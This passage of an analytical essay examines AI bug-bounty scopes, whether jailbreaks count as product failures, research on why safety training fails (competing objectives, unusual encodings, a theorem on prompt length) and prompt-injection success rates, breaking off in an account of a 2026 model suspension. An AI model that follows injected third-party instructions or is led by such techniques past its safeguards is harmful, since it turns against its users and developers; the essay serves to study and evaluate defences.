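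Google distinguishes attacks on other people from unwanted content. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a reward programme for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025. The programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of its main products, and it also pays for leaks of sensitive information and theft of a model's parameters. An attacker could cause several of these harms by prompt injection, so the exclusion applies only to injections that merely change what the model writes.

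Two years earlier, Google (2023) had also excluded harm that is "already possible with other tools", such as a harmful answer available online. OpenAI's exception for information from search engines applies the same idea. Both companies judge an answer partly by what it adds to the resources an attacker already has, so its text alone does not determine whether it counts.

Anthropic has the opposite policy on jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic is looking for techniques that work on more than one question. It gives approved testers a set of harmful questions and free access to a copy of its latest model, with the same classifiers that protect the public version. When Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks of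 its cybersecurity safeguards.

Developers started paying for jailbreaks fairly recently. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced technology, compared seven developers and listed a bounty on universal jailbreaks only for Anthropic. It listed no bounty programme at all for DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI, and Meta restricted its bounties to privacy and security.

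### What 264 vendors accept

The large developers are not typical of the industry. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the vulnerability-reporting policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine categories. They searched for the policies on bug bounty platforms, on the web and in the standard file where websites publish security contacts.

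The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. The other 168 had at least a contact address, but only 48, or 18% of the whole sample, mentioned AI risks. The researchers divided what those 48 policies said about AI into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two researchers independently sorted the same 100 passages. Their agreement was 0.816 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

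The policies treated different problems very differently:

| Problem | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers or stealing it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Jailbreaks are among the problems that vendors most often exclude, but this finding rests on only 11 mentions. Most of the 264 companies stated no position on them. The study also could not measure private bounties, through which OpenAI pays for jailbreaks.

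Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies explain how to report AI problems, although some offer no reward. Another 115 were silent about AI, and 103 were "restrictive". "Restrictive" is a little misleading, since 96 of the 103 had no channel for reports of any kind, and only seven explicitly refused reports about AI. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are all in the proactive group, so a company can be unusually open to reports about AI and still exclude jailbreaks.

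A company may fix AI vulnerabilities that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, did not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, but it fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent.

Vendors were most willing to accept a report when it described a breach of an ordinary security goal, such as keeping one customer's data away from another, and they accepted 91% of the problems described this way. A prompt that makes an assistant send out a stranger's files causes a data leak, whatever technique the attacker used. When a prompt instead makes the assistant explain how to prepare a poison, no security boundary has failed in the usual sense, and many vendors treat the answer as a content problem.

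That division fits a security team's work better than the harms that reach the public. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported AI incidents in the study, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The incident figures come from a public database that depends heavily on news coverage, so they probably overrepresent conspicuous failures relative to quiet ones. Piao and colleagues conclude that vendors should at least track reports about content, but do not conclude that vendors should pay for them.

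### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing all of them "may be completely infeasible".

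The argument about sessions works well for a tasteless joke, which only the person who asked for it will see, but badly for instructions to make a weapon, because the eventual victims are not part of the conversation. Google is right that its staff cannot easily measure the harm from what happens in the chat, but that harm could still be large.

A bounty needs a rule for duplicate submissions, because two testers may word a request differently while using the same weakness. The rule only decides who gets the money and has no bearing on the model's safety.

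If a model has endlessly many jailbreaks, as Google's remark about infinity suggests, paying for them one at a time would cost a great deal and might never make the model much harder to attack. But the developer also could not claim that no jailbreak works. At most it could claim that jailbreaks are rare, hard to find or limited in what they produce, and it would need evidence for that weaker claim.

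Google also says that attacks can be hard to reproduce. The same prompt may give different answers even when the model and its settings have not changed. When staff cannot reproduce a report, they don't know whether they are making a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred attempts. A company that gives up after ten attempts would miss an attack with a 1% success rate about 90% of the time. Someone who automated it would probably succeed within a hundred attempts.

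A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, argues that the programs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are each too narrow in scope. It says every developer should pay at least for jailbreaks that substantially help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also objects to OpenAI's requirement that an attack work half the time, since a terrorist group would need only one successful attempt.

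The objection to the 50% rule is sound in principle but somewhat misdirected, because OpenAI's announcement applies that figure to prompt injections and data theft by third parties, not to requests for weapon designs. The rule is still too strict for the attacks it covers. An injection that works 10% of the time would fall short of OpenAI's threshold, yet an attacker who reached a thousand people's agents with it could expect about a hundred victims. According to the forum post, the programme's rules also allow for less reliable attacks if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke, so how much the 50% figure matters depends on how OpenAI uses that exception.

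Piao and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion. They think the developers' explanations suggest that vendors are selling products they acknowledge can never be fixed, or at least not directly. They also give the best counterargument, which is that nobody expects the makers of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the grammar of an abusive letter, so it may be unreasonable to treat every bad use of a language model as a flaw. The comparison is persuasive for abusive letters, which people can write without help, but it doesn't cover a model that supplies expert knowledge the user lacks. Developers themselves treat that case differently when they build special safeguards for biology.

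### A reward is not a safety claim

A bounty is an offer to pay for certain reports, and a company may have many reasons not to pay for one. Google pays nothing for jailbreaks under its main programme, but it acknowledges that they have "real, negative effects" and says it is constantly working on better protection. In 2024 it planned separate grants for researchers who study them. Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks even though it said at the launch of Fable 5 that probably nobody can prevent them completely.

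A developer cannot dismiss a jailbreak just because its bug bounty excludes jailbreaks. If it has told customers that its model will not help them build weapons, that claim covers the behaviour whether or not the bounty pays for reports of it. Critics are also wrong to treat an exclusion as an admission that the company does not try to prevent the problem.

The exclusions matter more when a developer uses its bounty as evidence of safety. Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led to a fix. The rules excluded jailbreaks, so these numbers cannot show whether jailbreaks were rare. The forum post reports that OpenAI's safety programme had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, with a recent average payment of $250. Its author thinks the most likely explanation is that the systems are robust, but also suggests that too few people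 may have taken part or that OpenAI may have accepted too few reports. Without a public list of rejected reports, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

Confidentiality causes a similar problem for the programmes that do accept jailbreaks. Anthropic lets participants say they took part, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without its consent, even one it has already fixed. They also may not reveal the test questions or details of the classifiers. Much of this secrecy is justified, because a working method for getting biological weapons advice would be dangerous in public. But it leaves Anthropic as the main source for how many people tried, how often they succeeded and how long they needed, and it could publish those figures without revealing the methods.

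The size of the reward is also weak evidence of how strong the safeguards are. According to the forum post, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025, before the present $35,000. Better safeguards would raise the reward by making jailbreaks harder to find, but more dangerous models would also raise it by making each jailbreak matter more to the company. We can't tell from the amount alone which caused the increase.

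### Safety frameworks and system cards

A frontier safety framework sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will look for in its most advanced models and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. A system card reports on one model. Both are closer to safety claims than a bounty is, but the frameworks concern much worse harms than most jailbreak screenshots show.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses "critical capability levels" to mark where a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Instructions for stealing a car fall far below both thresholds, even if the developer has trained its model to refuse such requests.

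A framework mostly describes what the developer will do, so a harmful output cannot refute it the way it can refute a prediction. But the output can refute a judgement the developer makes under the framework, such as that a model's safeguards are good enough for release. To assess that judgement, outsiders need to know which attackers, how much effort and which harms the developer had in mind. The table compares documents from the three companies on these points. The bounty rows show what earns a reward, which may differ from what the company promises.

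| Document | Attacker and access | Effort or success | Harm covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, list for Fable 5's cyber classifiers, with the prediction in the system card | Top experts attacking the hosted model | Several days of continuous attack | Cyberattacks, by listed type of activity | Ordinary fraud; revealing the system prompt |
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Approved testers who can prompt the latest model and its classifiers | One technique that works across a set of questions | Detailed information about biological threats | Narrow jailbreaks; ordinary security flaws |
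| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Mainly people who attack or misuse agents, accounts and the platform | For third-party prompt injection, success at least half the time | Harmful actions by agents, data leaks and abuse of accounts | Jailbreaks; policy bypasses without demonstrable impact |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Approved testers with ChatGPT accounts | One technique that defeats a preset challenge | Help with biological threats | Other subjects |
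| Google, AI reward programme | People who attack other users or Google's systems | An effect on accounts, data or services | Changes to accounts, data leaks and theft of model parameters | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and other content problems |

Only the prediction in Anthropic's system card gives a duration for the attack, and it does not define what counts as a break. The list for the cyber classifiers specifies which activities they should block, but not how often they may fail. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers may change, so the list describes their intended behaviour at one point in time.

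OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company evaluates whether all its protections together are sufficient for a model's abilities and access. It does this before the model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. If one layer of protection fails, others should prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. By this standard, a jailbreak that defeats the model's refusals is evidence against one layer, and a critic must also check whether the other layers worked.

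Backing up a model with monitoring and account enforcement is a reasonable way to design a product, but it makes the safety claim harder to test from outside. A person with a chat window can show that the model gave a harmful answer, but usually can't see whether monitoring detected the conversation or whether staff would have closed the account before anything worse happened. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Publishing a safety case could help if the developer specified the attacker and what each layer of protection contributes, because outsiders could then check the argument one step at a time.

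A safety argument that depends on monitoring applies only in settings that are monitored. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal setting in which the models use tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of this new monitoring at about 20%. If a company later reduced such monitoring to save money, its earlier safety claim would no longer describe the product, even if the model had not changed.

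Constantin also reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to the threshold for critical cyber abilities. Frameworks need to change as models improve, but each release decision relies on the version in force at the time. Critics should judge the decision by that version, which requires the developer to keep the old text available.

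According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company wrote in February 2026 that it might in future have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate. It therefore set a goal, now archived, of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as well as its hundreds of bounty participants combined. The goal applied to the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

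Anthropic reported in October that it had met the goal, having built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic can now test against an attacker at least as strong as the bounty participants combined, but the classifiers still might not stop a large team working for a government. Anthropic says the new method could lead to the ability to stay ahead of such teams, so a claim based on the method should not assume that the company already has that ability.

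Developers need separate claims about misalignment, because a misaligned model may be dangerous without any attacker. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes several, including that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". For some catastrophic harms from use outside the company, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to reduce the danger.

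A user who tricks a model into explaining how to make explosives has not refuted any of these claims, since the model may have had no harmful aim of its own. It is harder to say what would refute them, because words such as "low" and "somewhat likely" allow for some failures and readers may take them to mean quite different probabilities. Anthropic lists reasons why it could be wrong, including that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. Critics can use this list to decide where to look for evidence, but it does not specify how much evidence would change the conclusion.

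### Does a usage policy limit the claim?

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic's revised policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, restricts weapons development, election interference and unauthorised surveillance, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI* (2026). It also forbids sustained and needless cruelty towards the model. Almost anyone who uses a jailbreak to cause serious harm will break such a rule, so a developer might be tempted to exclude every such case from its safety claim.

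But a rule for users doesn't describe what the product will do when somebody breaks the rule. A bank's ban on robbery doesn't limit its claim that its vault will resist robbers. Similarly, when a developer advertises protection against misuse, it means protection against people who ignore its policy. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, accepts this division of responsibility in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the developer's safeguards and testing determine whether people can use an AI system to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

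Treating the policy as a limit would also have an odd result. Anthropic's policy allows researchers to test how its models behave, and OpenAI promises legal protection for good-faith research into model safety, though its security bounty does not normally pay for it. A harmful answer obtained by one of these researchers would count against the claim, while the same answer obtained by a criminal would not, even though the criminal's success is surely more worrying.

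The policy can still make a product safer if the developer enforces it by closing accounts, but without enforcement it adds little protection against people willing to break it. The effect of enforcement belongs in the safety claim as a property of the monitored service, and testers can measure it by recording how many harmful requests an account can send before the developer acts.

Usage policies can properly limit a different sort of claim, one about customers who want correct and harmless results. Anthropic's revised policy clarifies its requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, and adds controls for cases where the model takes physical actions on its own. Suppose a developer requires a doctor to check the model's advice before a clinic acts on it, and the clinic skips the check. A patient's injury would then be weak evidence about whether the product is safe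 with the check in place. An investigator can establish that the clinic skipped the check without knowing whether anyone was hurt. It would still be fair to ask how often clinics skip it, because if the developer knows that most do, its claim covers only the few that use the product as required.

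## Does a jailbreak by an ordinary user show a failure or only misuse?

A jailbreak by an ordinary user, who controls the model only through an account and a text box, can be both misuse and a product failure. When the user wants help with a crime, nobody doubts the misuse, but people dispute whether the product has also failed. Similarly, if a customer fools a pharmacist with a forged prescription, the customer has committed fraud and the pharmacy's check has failed. How serious the pharmacy's failure is depends on how good the forgery was and how dangerous the drug is.

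### The argument that the product failed

The attacker in these cases needed only what the developer gives every customer. Developers also expect attacks, and they train models to refuse mainly because some people want harmful answers. A refusal is of little use against those people if it stops only the ones who give up at once.

Scott Alexander made a broader version of this argument in December 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI had worked hard to stop the chatbot from writing offensive or dangerous text, but users got it to write such text anyway. Alexander was worried less by the text itself than by the fact that a leading company had used its best method to get the behaviour it wanted and had failed. Later systems might run vital infrastructure, and people in the field had told him that they had no better method.

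The method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Alexander compared ChatGPT with an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence. Redwood had to find and correct about 6,000 bad outputs to halve the failure rate, and skilled prompt writers could still get around the training. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again. If that pattern continued, 60,000 examples would reduce the rate about a thousandfold, but it would never reach zero.

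He conceded that OpenAI might eventually reach the usual standard of computer security, where only an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can break in. He thought that might be enough for ChatGPT and the next few products, but not for a system where one failure would be disastrous, or for one clever enough to behave well only while people were watching. A jailbreak is good evidence about whether a single answer from a model could cause a disaster, but much weaker evidence about whether a model hides its intentions, because the jailbroken chatbot just went along with its user.

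*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes a similar position but is about superintelligent AI. It quotes a 2023 OpenAI statement that human feedback depends on people's ability to supervise a system, and that people won't be able to supervise one much smarter than they are. That problem would remain even if nobody could jailbreak a chatbot.

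### The argument that it was only misuse

The opposing argument is that the user is to blame, because the jailbroken model did what the user wanted, had no harmful aim of its own and didn't deceive them. This is partly right, since a jailbreak shows little about how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it.

It is less clear that the model was aligned. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment as building systems that try to do what their designers want. One of his examples of misalignment is a system that helps users break the law when its developer would prefer that it didn't. A successful jailbreak fits that description. If alignment meant doing what the user wants, the same answer would count as a success. People who say that a jailbreak is "not misalignment" therefore need to say whose wishes they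 mean.

Christiano wants to separate alignment from the content policies that companies use it to enforce. If alignment research succeeds, developers will be able to choose whether their systems write sexual content or comment on politics, and different developers may make different choices. He fears that people annoyed by overcautious chatbots will turn against alignment research. He cares about that research mainly because he thinks there is around a 10–20% chance that AI causes an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction.

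By this reasoning, a jailbreak that produces a crude joke shows that the developer failed to enforce its policy, but not that the policy matters. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a ranking of models that the company retired in January 2025, acknowledges that harm depends partly on what a product is for. Sexual role play might be acceptable in a companion app but inappropriate elsewhere. Instructions for a chemical weapon would be unacceptable in almost any product.

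Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that a model often lacks the information to distinguish good uses from bad ones. A phishing email, for example, can be an ordinary email that links to a malicious page, and the model has no access to the page. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write any emails. Someone could also ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model, such as the scanners that check incoming email.

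Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not excuse jailbreaks, however, because it is about misuse that requires no jailbreak. For example, a person can request a marketing email and use it for fraud without having to get past a refusal. They call jailbreaks "potentially fixable", and they think models should be trained to refuse some content that is harmful regardless of its use, such as sexual images of children. Their essay implies that even a model nobody could jailbreak would help some people do harm, which is a reason for developers not to treat a high refusal rate as proof that a product is safe.

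A case reported in 2026 is harder to classify. According to The Indian Express, the security firm LayerX got Claude to attack a computer network by claiming a legitimate professional purpose. Security firms attack their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses, and the model had no way to check whether anyone had given permission. If Anthropic closed the loophole, it might stop some criminals but also some defenders. LayerX had reported the loophole weeks earlier, and it was still open when the article appeared.

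This is the problem of missing context that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but a model that carries out an attack has much more context than one that writes a single email. Missing context therefore becomes a less convincing excuse as models do more of the work themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect monitoring to work better than refusals, because a reviewer can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone. Anthropic's monitoring did uncover a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, but only after they had used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and agencies. Experts told The Indian Express that the volume of traffic and the fear of blocking legitimate customers make monitoring unreliable.

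### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from using "safe" in different ways.

| What "safe" means | What an ordinary user's jailbreak shows | Who is mainly concerned with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves well when nobody attacks it | Little, because somebody worked to change its behaviour | Christiano, and Alexander when he discusses future systems |
| The model refuses harmful requests under pressure | A failure, if the developer wanted it to refuse | Alexander |
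| Serious harm is unlikely given the whole product | It depends on what the answer adds and what the other safeguards do | Narayanan and Kapoor |

One remaining disagreement is whether a failure to refuse is a warning about more powerful systems. Alexander thinks it is, because developers use the same kind of training for those systems. A safer, narrower conclusion is that this training presumably makes honesty no more certain than refusals. Measuring how often the trained tendency fails without an attacker requires separate tests. The other disagreement is whether work on existential safety has anything to do with present systems. In *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, Casper shares Christiano's worry about a backlash but argues that the two are generally related.

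The other disagreement is about where to put the defences. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, and that no blanket rule can settle which go where. That seems right. Email filters can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it, but someone who already has complete instructions for a weapon is much harder to stop, so a model's refusal matters more for weapons requests.

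### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why trained refusals fail, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a harmful request that the model can refuse only by disobeying harmless-looking instructions or continuing the text in an improbable way. The model sometimes complies with such requests.

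The other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training that gives it its general abilities. The model can therefore interpret some requests in forms that its safety training never included, and it may answer them as if they were harmless. The poems that jailbroke 31 systems may have worked this way.

Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 through a chat window, without changing the system prompt or earlier messages. They used 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own tests, which the safety training should have covered. Asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The researchers then tried 28 attack methods on each request, and at least one worked for every request on both models. On 317 further requests, the three best methods together got answers to 96% from GPT-4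 and 99% from Claude.

They also tested whether the attacks worked for the reasons they had proposed. For two attacks based on competing objectives, they changed the wording to remove most of the conflict with refusing. GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 22% to 6% for one and from 25% to zero for the other. To test mismatched generalisation, they used requests in an unusual encoding. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, but GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about a third, a new weakness created by its greater ability.

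Training against known attacks helped only with those attacks. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, but other methods still worked. Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not fix these failures, because the usual training objective still rewards a model for staying close to what it learned earlier, and a larger model has more abilities for safety training to cover.

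These models are from 2023, so the success rates don't show how vulnerable current models are. The researchers also counted any answer that addressed the request as a success, even if it was wrong, and could not look inside the models to confirm their explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and adds a third, lack of robustness. It also notes that researchers still don't fully understand why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time.

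### A theorem about prompts

If the gaps come from the training methods, better methods might remove them, though perhaps not all of them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, training that makes a bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it always leaves some prompt that brings the behaviour out.

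They treat a model as a probability distribution P over texts, and divide it into an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

One can think of each component as a kind of author in the training data. The weight α is the share of ill-behaved authors before any prompt, and safety training is supposed to make it very small.

A prompt changes these weights in the way that evidence changes the odds in a trial. If the text so far is much more typical of the ill-behaved authors, the model will continue more as they would. After a prompt s, the odds of the ill-behaved component are

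[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from the ill-behaved component raises the logarithm of these odds by at least β on average. A prompt of n such sentences then typically multiplies the odds by at least about e^(βn), so a long enough prompt outweighs even a very small α, provided α is above zero.

They score each sentence the model might write from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The ill-behaved component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. For any small ε, there is then a prompt that brings the average for the whole model below γ + ε, and the number of sentences it needs is

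(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Suppose β is 5, ε is 0.1 and α is one in a billion. The formula gives a length of about 4.9 sentences. If better training makes α a thousand times smaller, the length rises to about 6.3 sentences. The attacker has to write only 1.4 more sentences because the length depends on the logarithm of α. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models.

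They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, using traits such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration as the behaviours. Nobody can extract the real components from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the bad trait and used the copy's sentences as prompts for the original. The original model lost its good behaviour after roughly three sentences, and a system prompt telling it to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

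Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the version before that training. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour less likely but also easier to bring out with the right prompt.

Anyone can write a model as a mixture of two components, so that step assumes nothing about the model. But the proof also makes two substantial assumptions about real models. The components must stay clearly different however long the text becomes, and the ill-behaved one must stay bad after every prompt, including a reminder to behave. The result also concerns the next sentence, whereas useful help with a weapon would usually take a long and accurate answer.

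Even if all the theorem's assumptions hold, a short prompt that works may be hard to find. Wolf and colleagues found theirs with a fine-tuned copy of the model, which they could make because Llama's weights are public. Someone who can only send prompts would have to search in another way or hope that prompts found using a similar model also work. The theorem would therefore refute a claim that no prompt can ever succeed, but not a claim that nobody will find one within ten hours.

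### What the theorem leaves open about classifiers

The theorem describes a model with fixed weights, but most customers use a product that adds other safeguards. Suppose a prompt has made the model completely ill-behaved, but a classifier blocks 99.9% of its harmful answers. The theorem still holds for the model, but a user gets a harmful answer only once in a thousand attempts.

Wolf and colleagues consider a system that generates n answers and returns the best-behaved one. An attacker needs (ln n)/β more sentences to defeat it, or about 1.4 if n is 1,000 and β is 5. But such a system must return one of its answers even if all of them are bad, whereas a classifier can block them all.

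The theorem does not automatically apply to the whole product, even if the model and its classifier are treated as one distribution. Its proof depends on the prompt shifting the weights of the distribution's two components, and a classifier that discards an answer after the model has written it does not work that way.

None of this shows that a good enough classifier exists. Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards must be about as capable as the model they protect, since a weaker filter may fail to recognise a disguised request or answer that the model understands. The probe in Fable 5's cyber safeguards might partly avoid this problem because it reads the model's internal activations. Testers would have to find out whether it does, because the theorem doesn't settle the question.

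### Is a developer excused if nobody can stop every jailbreak?

Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told The Indian Express that determined people can bypass the guardrails, sometimes without much effort, and that this will probably remain a problem for some time. It may seem unfair to blame a developer for jailbreaks that nobody else can prevent either.

That is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it does little to defend a claim that implied the model was perfect. Engineers can't build a dam that survives every flood, so they state the size of flood it can withstand. A developer who expects some jailbreaks to succeed should likewise limit the safety claim to what the model can withstand.

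Large differences between products also weaken the excuse. In 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 attacking six models. The Indian Express reports that their prompts for misinformation worked every time on chatbots from Meta and DeepSeek and more than 80% of the time on models from Google and OpenAI. These results are all poor and may not apply to newer models, but FAR.AI's cost estimates from 2026 also differ widely between developers. If one model fails within minutes and a competitor's withstands expert attacks for days, the first model's developer can't blame a limit that applies to all models. At most, that limit explains the failures that remain in the best-protected product.

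Some failures also result from a choice. The newspaper reports that companies sometimes leave loopholes open because these may help legitimate users as well as criminals. That can be sensible, especially in cybersecurity, but the developer has then decided to allow certain harmful outputs and should say so in its safety claim.

For the worst harms, the developer can also withhold the ability from most customers, as Anthropic has done with Claude Mythos. If some jailbreak will probably work and a single success could be catastrophic, the developer has a reason to restrict access, so it would be strange to defend a general release by saying that nobody can prevent jailbreaks.

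### Prompt injection

The argument from misuse fails for prompt injection by a third party, because the user is the victim. A model that follows a stranger's hidden instructions acts against the wishes of both the user and the developer, so it is misaligned by either standard. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat prompt injection as a different kind of failure from the misuse their essay discusses.

The attacker needs even less access than an ordinary user. They need no account, only a way to put text where somebody else's model will read it. Closing the account involved, one of the developer's usual defences, would punish the victim and leave the attacker free to keep sending emails.

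According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's 2026 tracker found that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. The rate for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be about 0.16% for Argon and 17% for Nemotron. Developers can clearly do a great deal to prevent prompt injection, though none has eliminated it.

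Zico Kolter of Gray Swan warned that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. Models can make this mistake because the user's request and a stranger's email reach them as one text. Wolf's theorem also applies to both, since its proof does not depend on who wrote the prompt.

A developer can still limit its safety claim in ways that an outsider could check. The claim could cover only a version that reads nothing except what the user types, or exclude users who have turned off confirmation for each payment. But if the developer sells an assistant to read email and browse the web, the claim can't exclude hostile emails and web pages without excluding the job the assistant is sold to do.

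## How serious must a jailbreak be? The Fable 5 dispute of 2026

The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 required only typed prompts. Hardly anyone disputed that researchers at Amazon had got the model to do something it had at first refused. People disagreed about how much that mattered, and the industry had no agreed scale for judging it.

### From launch to suspension

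Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, which had fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government had not objected. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. Axios's sources said the researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

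Accounts of Friday, 12 June, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., allowed the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and gave no details of the threat. Both accounts can be true, since officials could have spent the morning asking for a withdrawal without explaining why.

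At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

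On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

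### What Anthropic had claimed

Anthropic's launch announcement cited outside testers as well as the 1,000 hours of its bug bounty. The outside testers had not found a universal jailbreak for long tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. In a partner's test, Fable 5 complied with none of the single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the tester added one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These results all described completed tests and did not promise anything about later attacks.

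On the evening of the suspension, Anthropic restated its position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It claimed that its safeguards greatly reduce the likelihood of misuse, and that any jailbreaks would be either narrow or very expensive to produce. It said that all its defences together made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market.

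On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities", meaning none of Mythos 5's exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. This claim is much broader than the one about universal jailbreaks, and Anthropic put it in those words only after the attack. But Anthropic had already implied something close to it in the launch announcement, which said that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's tests of hacking ability. Nobody had tried to evade the safeguards in those tests.

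### What the Amazon researchers found

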